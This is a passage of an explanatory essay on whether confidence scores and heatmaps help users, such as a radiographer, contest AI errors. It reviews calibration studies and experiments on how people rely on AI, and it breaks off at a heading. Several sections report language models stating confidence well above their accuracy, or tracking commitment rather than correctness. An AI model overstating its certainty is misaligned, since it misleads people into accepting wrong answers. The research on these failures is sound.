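A confidence score that is accurate at one hospital can be wrong at another simply because the patients differ. Suppose that 30% of the wrists at the developer's hospital are fractured, and that outputs of "fracture, 90%" are right 90% of the time there. Such an image raises the odds of a fracture from 3:7 to 9:1, a factor of 21. At a clinic where only 5% of wrists are fractured, the same image raises the odds from 1:19 to 21:19. The chance of a fracture is then 52.5%, but the screen still displays 90%. Different equipment can make the score even less accurate, because networks also learn features of a particular hospital's images that are unrelated to disease.

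*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* tested calibration on increasingly corrupted images. After temperature scaling, every model's calibration error tended to rise with the corruption. Without temperature scaling, some underconfident models seemed to become better calibrated, but only because their accuracy had fallen towards their low confidence.

### Confidence that language models state in words or numbers

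When a chatbot adds "90% confident" to an answer, it has usually generated the percentage as text, like the rest of its reply, rather than taking it from a softmax over a fixed set of labels. In a preregistered test of 11 models, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found an average stated confidence of 88% and an average accuracy of 79%.

Confidence scores were most inflated on hard questions, where models are most likely to be wrong, which is a problem for anyone using the scores to settle a dispute. On easy tests, most models were underconfident. In one hard task, models guessed the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and stated how likely the guess was to be within a certain number of years. At the smallest margin, one year, their average confidence was 34%, but the true probability was under 10%. Models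 designed to reason at length before answering were much better calibrated on this task, with an average error of 4 points against 15 for the others.

Some of those models date from 2024. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) reports results for 15 models, including newer ones, on 200 private multiple-choice questions. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% would expect to score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer at 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than such a guesser would, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

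The comparison with people used only one volunteer, who had a minute per question. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so a model can improve its score by answering more questions correctly. Even so, a score above 0.1875 from a model with reasonable accuracy means that it often gave wrong answers with high confidence. Users can't assume that a recent model is better, since Flash-Lite was one of the newest models tested.

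Small models, which can run on a company's own computers, often give almost useless confidence scores. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy in the models it audited. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), Ghosh, Kumar and Garg found that slightly different prompts produced barely correlated scores in five Qwen2.5 models. These models also had a deceptively low calibration error, because their scores clustered near their overall accuracy but did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

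Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, traced part of models' overconfidence to suggestibility, a tendency to accept claims they have little information about. A model that knows little about someone may give a 60% chance that the person was born in 1980, and also 60% for 1990. They correct for this by asking the model about several competing answers and dividing the first figure by the total, which gives 50% here. They also factor in how often the model repeats the same answer. On two sets of trivia questions, this method reduced calibration error by about 8 and 9 points compared with the best alternative. Without it, so many of one small model's scores were clustered at the top that a user who accepted only the answers with the highest scores would still have accepted about a quarter of the wrong answers.

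*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for stated confidence. On 100 trivia questions, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for another. Both figures are close to perfect, but the models made only nine and eight mistakes, so a few additional errors made with high confidence would have lowered them considerably. Asking again in equivalent words also moved the stated confidence for 4% to 9% of answers across an 80% cut-off. On harder material, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that confidence was usually lower for wrong answers than for right ones, but often still high. For one DeepSeek model on a low reasoning setting, average confidence was nearly the same for right and wrong answers.

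### Commitment and correctness

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, June 2026) examined whether stated confidence is an estimate of correctness at all. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence, without being told that a second step would follow. Each model then saw its answer again and had to choose between giving it to an imaginary user and replying "I don't know".

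Stated confidence predicted the later choice better than whether the answer was right. Across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt, the AUROC averaged 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness. The AUROC for correctness ranged from 0.51 to 0.77, so in the worst case high stated confidence was hardly any evidence that the answer was right.

This gap could arise even if stated confidence were just a model's estimate of its chance of being right. If the model withholds answers when that estimate falls below some cut-off, the estimate will predict whether it answers better than it predicts whether the answer is right, because the choice depends on the estimate and the truth doesn't. To test this, Kumaran used the probabilities that four non-reasoning models gave to the answer options, which separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. He removed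 the part of stated confidence that these probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would give its answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but was close to chance at predicting correctness, at 0.49. If stated confidence were only an imprecise estimate of correctness, the remainder should have predicted neither.

The models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, so a model's willingness to commit to an answer is weak evidence that the answer is correct. Option probabilities are not a ready replacement for stated confidence. In the models that reason at length, stated confidence was the better guide to correctness in four of the seven comparisons, perhaps because much of the uncertainty arises during the reasoning and no longer shows in the final choice. The result suggests that "95% confident" is best read mainly as a sign that a chatbot would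 give the same answer again, so someone disputing the answer would learn little by asking whether the chatbot stands by it.

### Testing whether a heatmap depends on the model

A heatmap has no percentage to compare with accuracy, so researchers have mostly tested its faithfulness. In the best-known test, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that looks the same afterwards can't have been explaining it.

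Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed, so it passed. Guided Backpropagation, which traces influence back to individual pixels while discarding negative values, produced almost the same picture no matter how much of the network was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the two methods. Both guided methods' maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using a trained model. On a wrist X-ray, such a map could trace the edges of a fracture even if the network had never learned to recognise one.

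Later work made the test look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, pointed out that a method producing pure noise would pass easily, since one patch of noise never resembles another. They also argued that randomising a network's later layers should leave a faithful map partly unchanged, because anything the early layers ignore, such as a stretch of grass, remains irrelevant. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reported a heatmap method that failed badly by one measure, with a similarity of 0.963 out of 1 between the maps before and after randomisation, but passed by another, because the maps' brightest regions overlapped hardly more than they would by chance.

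Another kind of test hides the parts of the image that the heatmap ranks highest and records how quickly the model's confidence falls. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran this test on a network that classifies breast MRI scans. When they blacked out regions in the order Grad-CAM ranked them, confidence fell about as fast as when they chose regions at random. When they instead removed the regions from the network's computation, Grad-CAM was clearly better than random. Most methods that explain a specific label marked the lesion in malignant cases, but they differed considerably in faithfulness. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, and found that rankings of explanation methods may not carry over from one model to another.

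These tests can expose a bad method, but passing them is only weak evidence that a method is good. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be useless for the task.

### Right place, wrong conclusion

*Evaluating Explainability* (2025) notes that faithfulness and accuracy are separate properties. Suppose the software mistakes a blood vessel's channel through the bone for a fracture. A faithful heatmap will be brightest over the channel, because the channel misled the network. The radiographer then sees a bright patch over a dark line, just as she would if the software had found a real fracture. The heatmap can confirm that the software responded to the line, but it can't show whether the line is a fracture.

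The usual rescaling of each map to its own maximum can also make weak evidence look strong. *CHiQPM* (2025) gives the step, for a map S, as

$$S_{\text{shown}} = \frac{S}{\max(S)}$$

Dividing a heatmap by its highest value gives it a peak of 1, whether it originally peaked at 20 or 0.2. A common variant subtracts the lowest value first, which can stretch slight variations over the whole colour range. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) found that this sort of scaling substantially increased the highlighting on images that didn't contain the relevant feature.

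Developers can avoid the problem by using one fixed scale for all images, as *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends. In *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps* (2024), heatmaps faded as the model's confidence fell, but only when they shared a common scale. CHiQPM instead dims a feature's map when the feature is weakly active. Either change would let a user see that a signal is weak, but not that a strong signal is wrong.

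### Chest X-rays at a new hospital

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, November 2026) compared how well heatmaps and confidence scores reveal individual errors. The researchers trained two networks, one convolutional and one vision transformer, on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They then tested both networks on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, covering up to 12 possible findings per X-ray, such as fluid in the lungs or an enlarged heart. Panels of three or five radiologists provided the correct answers for the Stanford and Hanoi X-rays.

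Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false alarms, depending on the network and the hospital. The cut-offs for reporting a finding also transferred badly between hospitals. The convolutional network detected 42% of cases of pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) at its own hospital, but under 1% at Stanford. It still tended to give higher scores to patients with oedema there, but the cut-off was far too high.

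For confidence, the investigators used the distance between the network's score and its cut-off. For heatmaps, they calculated how strongly the colour was concentrated on the chest:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the heat that falls on the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

If the chest covers 60% of the image and has 90% of the heat, E is 1.5. If the heat is spread evenly, E is 1. If sensible-looking heatmaps tended to accompany correct findings, true findings should have had higher values than false alarms. The table gives each measure's AUROC for distinguishing true findings from false alarms, using Grad-CAM heatmaps.

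| Network and hospital | Confidence | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, NIH | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Convolutional, Stanford | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.68 | 0.52 |

Confidence was better everywhere, though only moderately good. The heatmap measure was close to a coin toss except for the convolutional network in Hanoi.

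Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether heatmaps catch errors that confidence misses. They used half of the NIH test patients to fit two formulas for predicting errors. The first used confidence and how much the network's output changed when the image was flipped. The second also used the heatmap. Adding the heatmap never raised the AUROC by a meaningful amount, and the results rule out a gain of more than 0.011. On the Hanoi data, it lowered the AUROC for predicting the convolutional network's errors from 0.67 to 0.65.

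The heatmap did harm in Hanoi because its relation to correctness was the reverse of what it had been at the NIH. At the NIH, once the formula accounted for confidence, findings with heat concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to be false alarms, so the formula counted that pattern against a finding. In Hanoi, findings with that pattern were more likely to be true. Two other explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, also became more informative in Hanoi, which suggests that Grad-CAM didn't cause the reversal. The mix of diseases probably explains much of it, since the heatmap was close to useless for any single type of finding at both places. A radiologist who had learned at one hospital which heatmaps to distrust could therefore be misled at another.

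Both networks had passed the randomisation test, so their heatmaps did depend on what they had learned, but this didn't make the maps useful for finding errors. Chapagai and colleagues also show that in networks built like their convolutional one, the values in the full Grad-CAM map, before negative values are set to zero, add up to the label's raw score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The heatmap therefore shows where the evidence behind the score is located and isn't an independent check on the score. Dividing each map by its maximum removes the overall strength of the evidence and leaves only its location, which was less informative in this study.

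The heatmap measure was crude. Fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's reported findings had less heat on the chest than an even spread would give, so nearly every map looked acceptable, whether or not the finding was real. A radiologist would check more closely whether the heat was on the right structure. At Stanford, the brightest point fell within the radiologists' outline for 54% of all the findings they had marked, and for 69% of those that the convolutional network reported. There may be some link between location and correctness, but for the transformer the share fell from 37% of all marked findings to 15% of those it reported. A radiologist would also need to know where the abnormality was to use this check, and would then have little need for the heatmap.

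Heatmaps did help detect missed findings, but under conditions that few hospitals meet. When the convolutional network missed a finding, the heatmap for that finding tended to be more concentrated on the chest than when the finding was truly absent. Confidence scores already captured most of this difference, because missed findings often scored just below the cut-off. But after the investigators refitted their formulas with correct answers from the new hospital, adding the heatmap raised the AUROC for missed findings by 0.02 to 0.05 in three of the four combinations of network and new hospital. To use the heatmap this way, a radiographer shown "no fracture" would need software that displayed the "fracture" heatmap anyway, and enough checked local cases to interpret it.

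### What a user could infer

The false alarms in Hanoi give an idea of the most a user could learn from each display. Of the findings the convolutional network reported there, 43% were real. The share was 58% in the half with the highest confidence scores and 29% in the other half. When the findings are sorted by the plausibility of their heatmaps instead, the shares are 50% and 37%. At the NIH, 35% of the findings in the half with the more plausible heatmaps were real, compared with 38% in the other half.

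A user could therefore reasonably treat a low score as a reason to press her objection and a high score as some evidence against it. To judge how strong that evidence is, she needs to know how often outputs with that score have been right at her own hospital, because the displayed percentage may be far from the actual rate. Without that information, she can only compare scores from the same system. Even among high-scoring findings in Hanoi, about four in ten were false alarms.

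A heatmap can at best show a doctor reading an X-ray where to look again. If she finds an abnormality there that she had overlooked, she has a good reason to change her mind, and she can point it out to a colleague on the X-ray itself. The heatmap gives her no further reason to give up her own reading if she finds nothing there.

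## Experiments on confidence scores

In many systems, outputs with high confidence scores are right more often than those with low scores, so people who use the scores sensibly should follow high-scoring outputs more often. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether people do this. They recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and asked them to predict whether people in the 1994 US census had earned more than $50,000 a year.

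For each person, participants saw eight facts, such as age, occupation and marital status. Each fact came with the number of people in ten with that characteristic who earned above $50,000. Participants practised on 20 cases and then worked through 40 more. Each time, they made their own prediction before choosing between it and the model's. They earned five cents for a right final answer and lost two cents for a wrong one.

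Half of the participants saw confidence scores, under nearly ideal conditions. The researchers had checked that the scores closely matched the model's accuracy. After every case, they told participants whether the model had been right, so that participants could learn how much to rely on the scores. They also worded each score as a frequency, "The model's prediction is correct N times out of 10", which may be easier to understand than a percentage.

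Participants who saw scores switched to the model's prediction more often, mostly when its confidence was above 80%. Between 60% and 80%, the scores made little difference. Below 60%, participants seemed to trust the model less if they could see its confidence. Participants who saw no scores switched at about the same rate whatever the model's confidence was.

Participants responded to the size of the score, as they would if they were deferring rationally. If they had deferred simply because a number looked scientific, a score of 55% should also have made them switch more often. An authority effect limited to high scores is still possible, because this experiment can't distinguish it from rational deference.

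The switching figures combine two tasks. Half of the participants had to decide whether to hand each case over to the model without seeing its prediction. Every case they handed over counted as a switch, even if they and the model would have agreed. The scores had much the same effect in both tasks, but only 36 people saw predictions that conflicted with their own, and only 18 of them also saw scores.

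In a follow-up, nine people saw charts of feature contributions instead of scores. They switched about as often as the nine people in the matching group who had seen neither, and less often than the nine who had seen scores. Groups this small can reveal only large effects, so the result is weak evidence that such charts make no difference.

### Why accuracy stayed the same

Participants working alone were right in 65% of cases, and the model was right in 75%. Confidence scores made no significant difference to the accuracy of the final answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because people and the model tended to get the same cases wrong.

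Some simple arithmetic supports their explanation. With two possible answers, exactly one side is right in every dispute. The cases in which both are right count equally towards each side's accuracy, so they cancel out when one accuracy is subtracted from the other:

$$P(\text{only AI right}) - P(\text{only user right}) = P(\text{AI right}) - P(\text{user right})$$

Whichever side is more accurate overall is also right in most disputes. Participants were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, so the model was right in most disputes even when its score was below 60%. Someone with only the scores to go on would have done best to follow the model every time. Participants who became warier at low scores were behaving as developers hope users will, but their own answers were no better in those cases. At high scores they were right to switch more often, but they seldom disagreed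 with the model there.

A confidence score should be more useful to someone who has information the model lacks. The researchers tried to create this situation by training a second model without marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, and telling half of the participants about the omission. But the second model was almost as accurate as the first, and participants relied on the two about equally.

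Zhang and colleagues don't report how often people switched to wrong predictions, but the experiment's design gives a rough idea of which errors became harder to challenge. Each participant saw eight cases from each ten-point band of confidence. If the model was right about 55% of the time in the lowest band, 65% in the next, and so on, its errors were distributed as follows.

| Displayed confidence | Cases | Expected errors |
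|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 8 | 3.6 |
| 60–70% | 8 | 2.8 |
| 70–80% | 8 | 2.0 |
| 80–90% | 8 | 1.2 |
| 90–100% | 8 | 0.4 |
| Total | 40 | 10 |

Fewer than two of the ten errors fell in the bands where scores clearly increased switching. But if the same model had displayed every score 20 points too high, capped at 100%, every output with an accurate score of 60% or more would have appeared at 80% or more. Those outputs include more than six of the ten errors. If people responded to inflated scores as they did to accurate ones, the display would discourage them from challenging most of the model's mistakes.

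### Scores that are too high or too low

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to misleading confidence scores. They asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer with a percentage and a coloured bar, and then made a final choice. They practised on ten photographs and did 30 more in the main test, and nobody told them which answers were right.

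The AI was right 70% of the time for all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% for one group of 42 people, 70% for another and 80% for the third. In the table, "misuse" means switching to a wrong answer from the AI, and "disuse" means failing to switch to a right one.

| Average displayed confidence | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of the AI's answer | 40% | 57% | 70% |
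| Misuse | 30% | 28% | 41% |
| Disuse | 83% | 73% | 73% |
| Gain in accuracy over own first answers (points) | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |

The paper doesn't make clear what these rates are percentages of. Misuse can't be a share of all photographs, since the AI was wrong on only 30% of them. Still, people who saw inflated scores clearly accepted more wrong answers than people who saw accurate ones. They also switched more often but gained less accuracy, so the extra switching lost them more right answers than it gained. Scores that were too low reduced accuracy about as much, because they led people to reject good advice.

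The inflation was modest. A ten-point gap is about what Michael and colleagues measured in language models.

Few participants noticed when the AI was overconfident. After the practice photographs, the researchers asked everyone whether the AI's confidence was too low, about right or too high. Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI chose "too high", fewer than the 14 expected if they had picked at random. Most thought the scores were about right. The group also rated its trust in the AI about the same as the other groups did. Without the correct answers, participants had little chance of finding out that the scores were inflated.

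In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told each participant whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and showed them the correct answers during practice. Of the 42 people with the overconfident AI, 31 recognised the problem. Compared with the first experiment, misuse fell from 41% to 32%, but disuse rose from 73% to 80%, and the gain in accuracy was about the same (8.0 points against 7.2). People had come to trust the AI's answers less, as well as its scores, although the answers were as accurate as before. After the warning, they were more willing to challenge the AI but no better at choosing when to challenge it.

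These experiments show that people accept more wrong answers when the confidence score is inflated and nothing else changes. This effect doesn't require an authority cue, because participants had no reason to suspect the scores. The experiments had no group without scores, so they can't show whether an inflated score is worse than none.

Fregosi (2025), in *How to Explain in XAI?*, summarises a later study with similar results. Calibrated scores improved accuracy and made people less likely to follow wrong advice or keep their own wrong answers. When the scores were miscalibrated, for example showing high certainty for wrong outputs, people followed bad advice or disregarded good advice. The summary gives no figures, so it adds evidence for the direction of the effect but not its size.

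### Effects on people's confidence in themselves

Whether users challenge an output also depends on how sure they are of their own answers. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are You Really Sure?* that people weigh the AI's confidence against their own, which they often misjudge. They may dismiss good advice when they are overconfident or accept bad advice when they are underconfident. When the researchers helped people judge their own confidence more accurately, underreliance on the AI fell but overreliance didn't.

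The AI's scores may also change how sure people are of themselves. In Li, Yang and colleagues' *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), 270 people made income predictions like those in Zhang's experiment and stated how confident they were in each. They did 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was 80% accurate and its confidence scores averaged 80%. Participants were right about 64% of the time on their own.

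People's average confidence in their own answers moved closer to 80% while they worked with the AI. It stayed closer after the AI was gone, although their accuracy hadn't changed. This also happened to people who had only watched the AI decide. The effect was weaker when participants were told after each case whether they had been right, and the change in their confidence was no longer statistically significant once they were working alone again.

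The change in participants' confidence probably wasn't all due to the scores. The study had no group that worked with the AI without seeing scores, and people may have become more confident with practice. Li and colleagues point out that some participants who started more confident than the AI became less confident, which practice wouldn't explain. However, people with unusually high averages in one round tend to be closer to the middle in the next anyway. The difference between people with and without feedback is better evidence that something about the situation, not just repetition, affected their confidence.

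A rise in self-confidence could make the AI's outputs easier to challenge, because people who feel surer of themselves may listen less to advice, whether it is good or bad. During the rounds with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving towards its level of confidence made them more overconfident. Among those who used the AI as an adviser, people with worse-calibrated confidence missed more good advice but also accepted less bad advice, and their final answers were slightly less accurate. These findings are correlations, but they fit the explanation.

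The risk to contestability comes after someone has switched to the AI's answer, because they may also take on its confidence. In the adviser group, participants' average confidence differed from the AI's by 7.9 points for their first answers and 3.0 points for their final answers. The difference was also smaller when the final answer agreed with the AI's than when it didn't. A radiographer who gives up her reading for an output of "no fracture, 95%" might become nearly that certain and see no reason to ask a radiologist for a second opinion. Li and colleagues didn't test this, because their participants had nobody else to consult.

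The adviser group switched to the AI's answer in at least 62% of conflict cases. The AI was 16 points more accurate than its users, and they disagreed in about 31 of every 100 cases. By the formula above, the AI was right in 16 more of those 31 cases than the users were, or roughly three quarters of them. Following the AI more often than not was therefore sensible, and many participants could have improved their results by switching more.

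### Contrary results

Other experiments found that displaying confidence helped, put people off or made little difference. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) report in *Engaging with AI* that it helped. They asked 108 people 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes. Participants answered each question alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing one of six displays, with 18 people per display.

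In the second round, participants saw the AI's answer but not its confidence level. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their right answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they corrected themselves in 200 of 481 cases (42%). So they were about as likely to follow the AI when it was wrong as when it was right.

Those who then saw confidence levels became significantly more accurate, while their average rating of trust in the AI hardly changed, going from 5.2 to 5.0. This suggests that people used the information without simply becoming more trusting. But the improvement can't all be attributed to the confidence levels, because the display also included an estimate of the user's own performance, and participants were by then considering the question for the third time. Chen and colleagues don't report overreliance separately for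 each display, so people may have become more accurate by rejecting more wrong answers or by accepting more right ones.

People seemed to resist confident AI verdicts in an experiment on lying, reported in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025). The 373 participants each read ten short accounts of operations, car accidents and missed deadlines and judged whether they were true. A supposed AI's verdict appeared on a slider from −50 (a confident "lie") to +50 (a confident "true"), and participants gave their own on a second slider. The researchers presented the AI as 89% accurate to some participants and 54% accurate to the others, and supplied verdicts to match.

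The researchers expected people to stay closest to the confident verdicts of the accurate AI. Instead, when the AI called an account a lie, the distance between the two sliders grew with the AI's confidence. When it called an account true, the distance was about the same at every confidence level. With both kinds of verdict combined, the distance grew with confidence only for the AI that people believed to be 54% accurate, and it is reasonable to be suspicious of high confidence from an AI that barely beats guessing.

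The distance between a participant's slider and the AI's is an imperfect measure of rejection. If the AI's slider is at −45 and a participant puts hers at −25, they are 20 points apart, but she still agrees that the account is a lie. If the AI's slider is at −5 and she puts hers at +5, they are only 10 points apart, but she has reversed the verdict. People who avoid the ends of a scale will therefore seem to resist confident verdicts. But this habit should have affected confident verdicts of "true" just as much, so people probably did resist confident accusations.

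Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest unless they have strong reasons not to, and are reluctant to accuse someone falsely. Participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies also departed further from its verdicts, though most people are little better than chance at spotting lies. When participants used the 89% accurate AI, their ratings separated true accounts from lies with an AUROC of 0.76, well above chance but below the AI's 0.90. They relied on the AI a good deal, but would have been more accurate if they had relied on it more.

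The researchers assigned the confidence levels in this experiment at random, so high-confidence verdicts were no more likely to be right than low-confidence ones. Participants couldn't have known this. If high scores worked as an authority cue, participants' judgements should have been closer to the AI's when the scores were high, and the distances between the sliders show no sign of that. However, participants didn't record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, so it isn't possible to calculate a switch rate.

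### Expert quiz players

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung et al., 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams for small prizes. For each question used to study AI advice, the team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, before giving a final answer. The AI teammates used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed.

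Confidence did not strongly predict whether teams switched. One of the researchers reviewed recordings of the matches and noted the reasons teams gave for revising their answers. Agreement involving the AIs accounted for 55% of revisions and the players' own knowledge for 35%. Confidence scores accounted for only 2%, and the answers teams chose on that basis were right about half the time.

The players had good reason to disregard the scores. When they disagreed with the AIs, the AIs' confidence was close to useless for choosing the right answer. Players also saw the AIs make glaring mistakes. In another part of the game, where the AIs could answer on their own, one answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. Another team correctly switched from one AI's answer, given with 95% confidence, to the other AI's answer, given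 with 80%, because the second AI's explanation cited the wording of the question.

Teams gave up a correct answer for an AI's wrong one in only 1.7% of the cases in which they could have, and they failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9%. Agreement between the AIs, or between an AI and the team, was much more persuasive than a high confidence score. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one more than 10% of the time. When one AI repeated a team's own mistake, the team missed the chance to correct it 64.5% of the time.

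Every team saw scores, so the study has no comparison group without them. Scores may also have swayed players who didn't mention them, or a high score may have led a team to discuss the explanation by drawing attention to it. Still, the experienced people in the study worked with prominent confidence scores and could trace few of their mistakes to them.

### What people think a language model knows

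Chatbots often give an answer without a confidence score, so users have to estimate how likely the answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared people's estimates with the models' confidence. Participants read answers and explanations from three language models, all released by 2024, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

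When people saw the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates of whether an answer was right were less well calibrated than the models' internal confidence and were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. People were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, even when those answers were no more accurate. Length acted much like an authority cue, even though the display included no number.

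Steyvers and colleagues then matched the explanations to the model's confidence, using more hesitant wording when the model was less sure. For all three models, people's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, though they were generally still less well calibrated than the models' own confidence. This result favours showing uncertainty in some form, because people took in the information when they were given it. But the participants were estimating probabilities and had no answers of their own to defend, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have challenged more wrong outputs.

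Even if users knew exactly how confident a model was, many errors would go undetected. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), language models' confidence typically separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. A user who accepted only high-scoring answers would face the same trade-off. The confidence scores shown to the quiz players were even less informative, probably in part because the AI's mistakes are more common among disputed answers.

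### Why the results differ

Four of the experiments are similar enough to compare.

| Experiment | Were high-scoring outputs more accurate? | Did people learn the right answers as they went? | Response to high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, income | Yes | Yes | More switching |
| Li and colleagues, city photos | Scores 10 points too high on average | No | More switching, including to wrong answers |
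| Loconte and colleagues, lying | No | No | Same distance from the AI, or greater |
| Gor and colleagues, quiz | Hardly, in disputes | Yes | Few revisions based on scores |

Differences in calibration and feedback explain much of the disagreement between the experiments. The people predicting incomes could see that their confidence scores were accurate, so they used them. The quiz players were given poor confidence scores, saw them fail and mostly paid attention to other things. The people looking at city photographs had inflated scores and no way to check them, so they relied on them and made mistakes as a result. In all three experiments, people seem to have taken the scores roughly at face value until experience gave them a reason not to.

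The experiment on lying doesn't fit this pattern, since its participants couldn't check the scores either. The difference is probably due to the kind of judgement involved, because accusing someone has social consequences that guessing about a city doesn't, and people think they are good at spotting lies. Accepting an output of "no fracture" involves no accusation and lets everyone get on with their work, so the reluctance that protected people against confident accusations may not protect a patient with a missed fracture.

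Expertise probably matters too, though not always for the better. Some of the strongest quiz teams relied too little on the AIs, and some of the weakest relied too much. Unlike the online participants, the quiz players could also talk decisions over with teammates, so their resistance to confident mistakes may not have come from expertise alone.

These experiments don't show how higher stakes would affect people's willingness to challenge a confidence score, because none of them varied the stakes. A wrong final answer cost Zhang's participants two cents and Loconte's participants nothing. Higher stakes might make people check more carefully, but they might also make people more afraid of overruling a 95% score and being wrong.

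Feedback is the condition a hospital could most easily lack. If a radiographer drops her objection and the patient goes home, she may never find out that there was a fracture. Her situation is most like that of the people with the city photographs, who accepted more wrong answers because of an inflated score and mostly thought the score was about right.

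## Experiments on heatmaps and highlighted regions

Unlike a percentage, a heatmap gives users a place on the image to check. If software reports pneumonia, a lung infection, but the heatmap highlights the patient's collarbones, a doctor has a reason to doubt the output. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical software, has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a randomised study in the medical journal *JAMA* that tested whether this kind of review catches the errors of a model they had deliberately biased.

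### A model that recognised age instead of pneumonia

The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly, and saw each patient's symptoms, test results and chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways.

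Participants first assessed two patients without AI, and their average accuracy was 73.0%. They then assessed six patients with a model's ratings of how likely each disease was. The ratings came from a reasonably accurate model for three of these patients and from a biased one for the other three. The investigators randomly assigned 226 participants to see heatmaps with the ratings and 231 to see only the ratings.

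| Change from baseline accuracy (points) | Ratings only | Ratings and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Each participant who finished the study made nine judgements with the biased model, so a loss of 11.3 points amounts to about one extra mistake per person. The heatmaps seem to have prevented one of these mistakes for every five participants, but the difference of 2.3 points between the groups (before rounding) was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have done slight harm or recovered nearly two thirds of the loss.

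The heatmaps didn't help clinicians challenge a biased model, but they didn't appear to make it harder to challenge either. With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did slightly better than those who saw only ratings, though the interval includes a small harm of up to about three points. Most of the harm came from the ratings themselves. Participants didn't record a diagnosis before they saw the ratings, so the study can't provide a switch rate.

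According to The Hospitalist, accuracy fell mainly because participants diagnosed diseases that the patients didn't have. A radiographer who sees "no fracture" risks the opposite error, missing a fracture that the patient does have, and the study offers little evidence on whether a heatmap would help her.

### Why an obvious clue went unused

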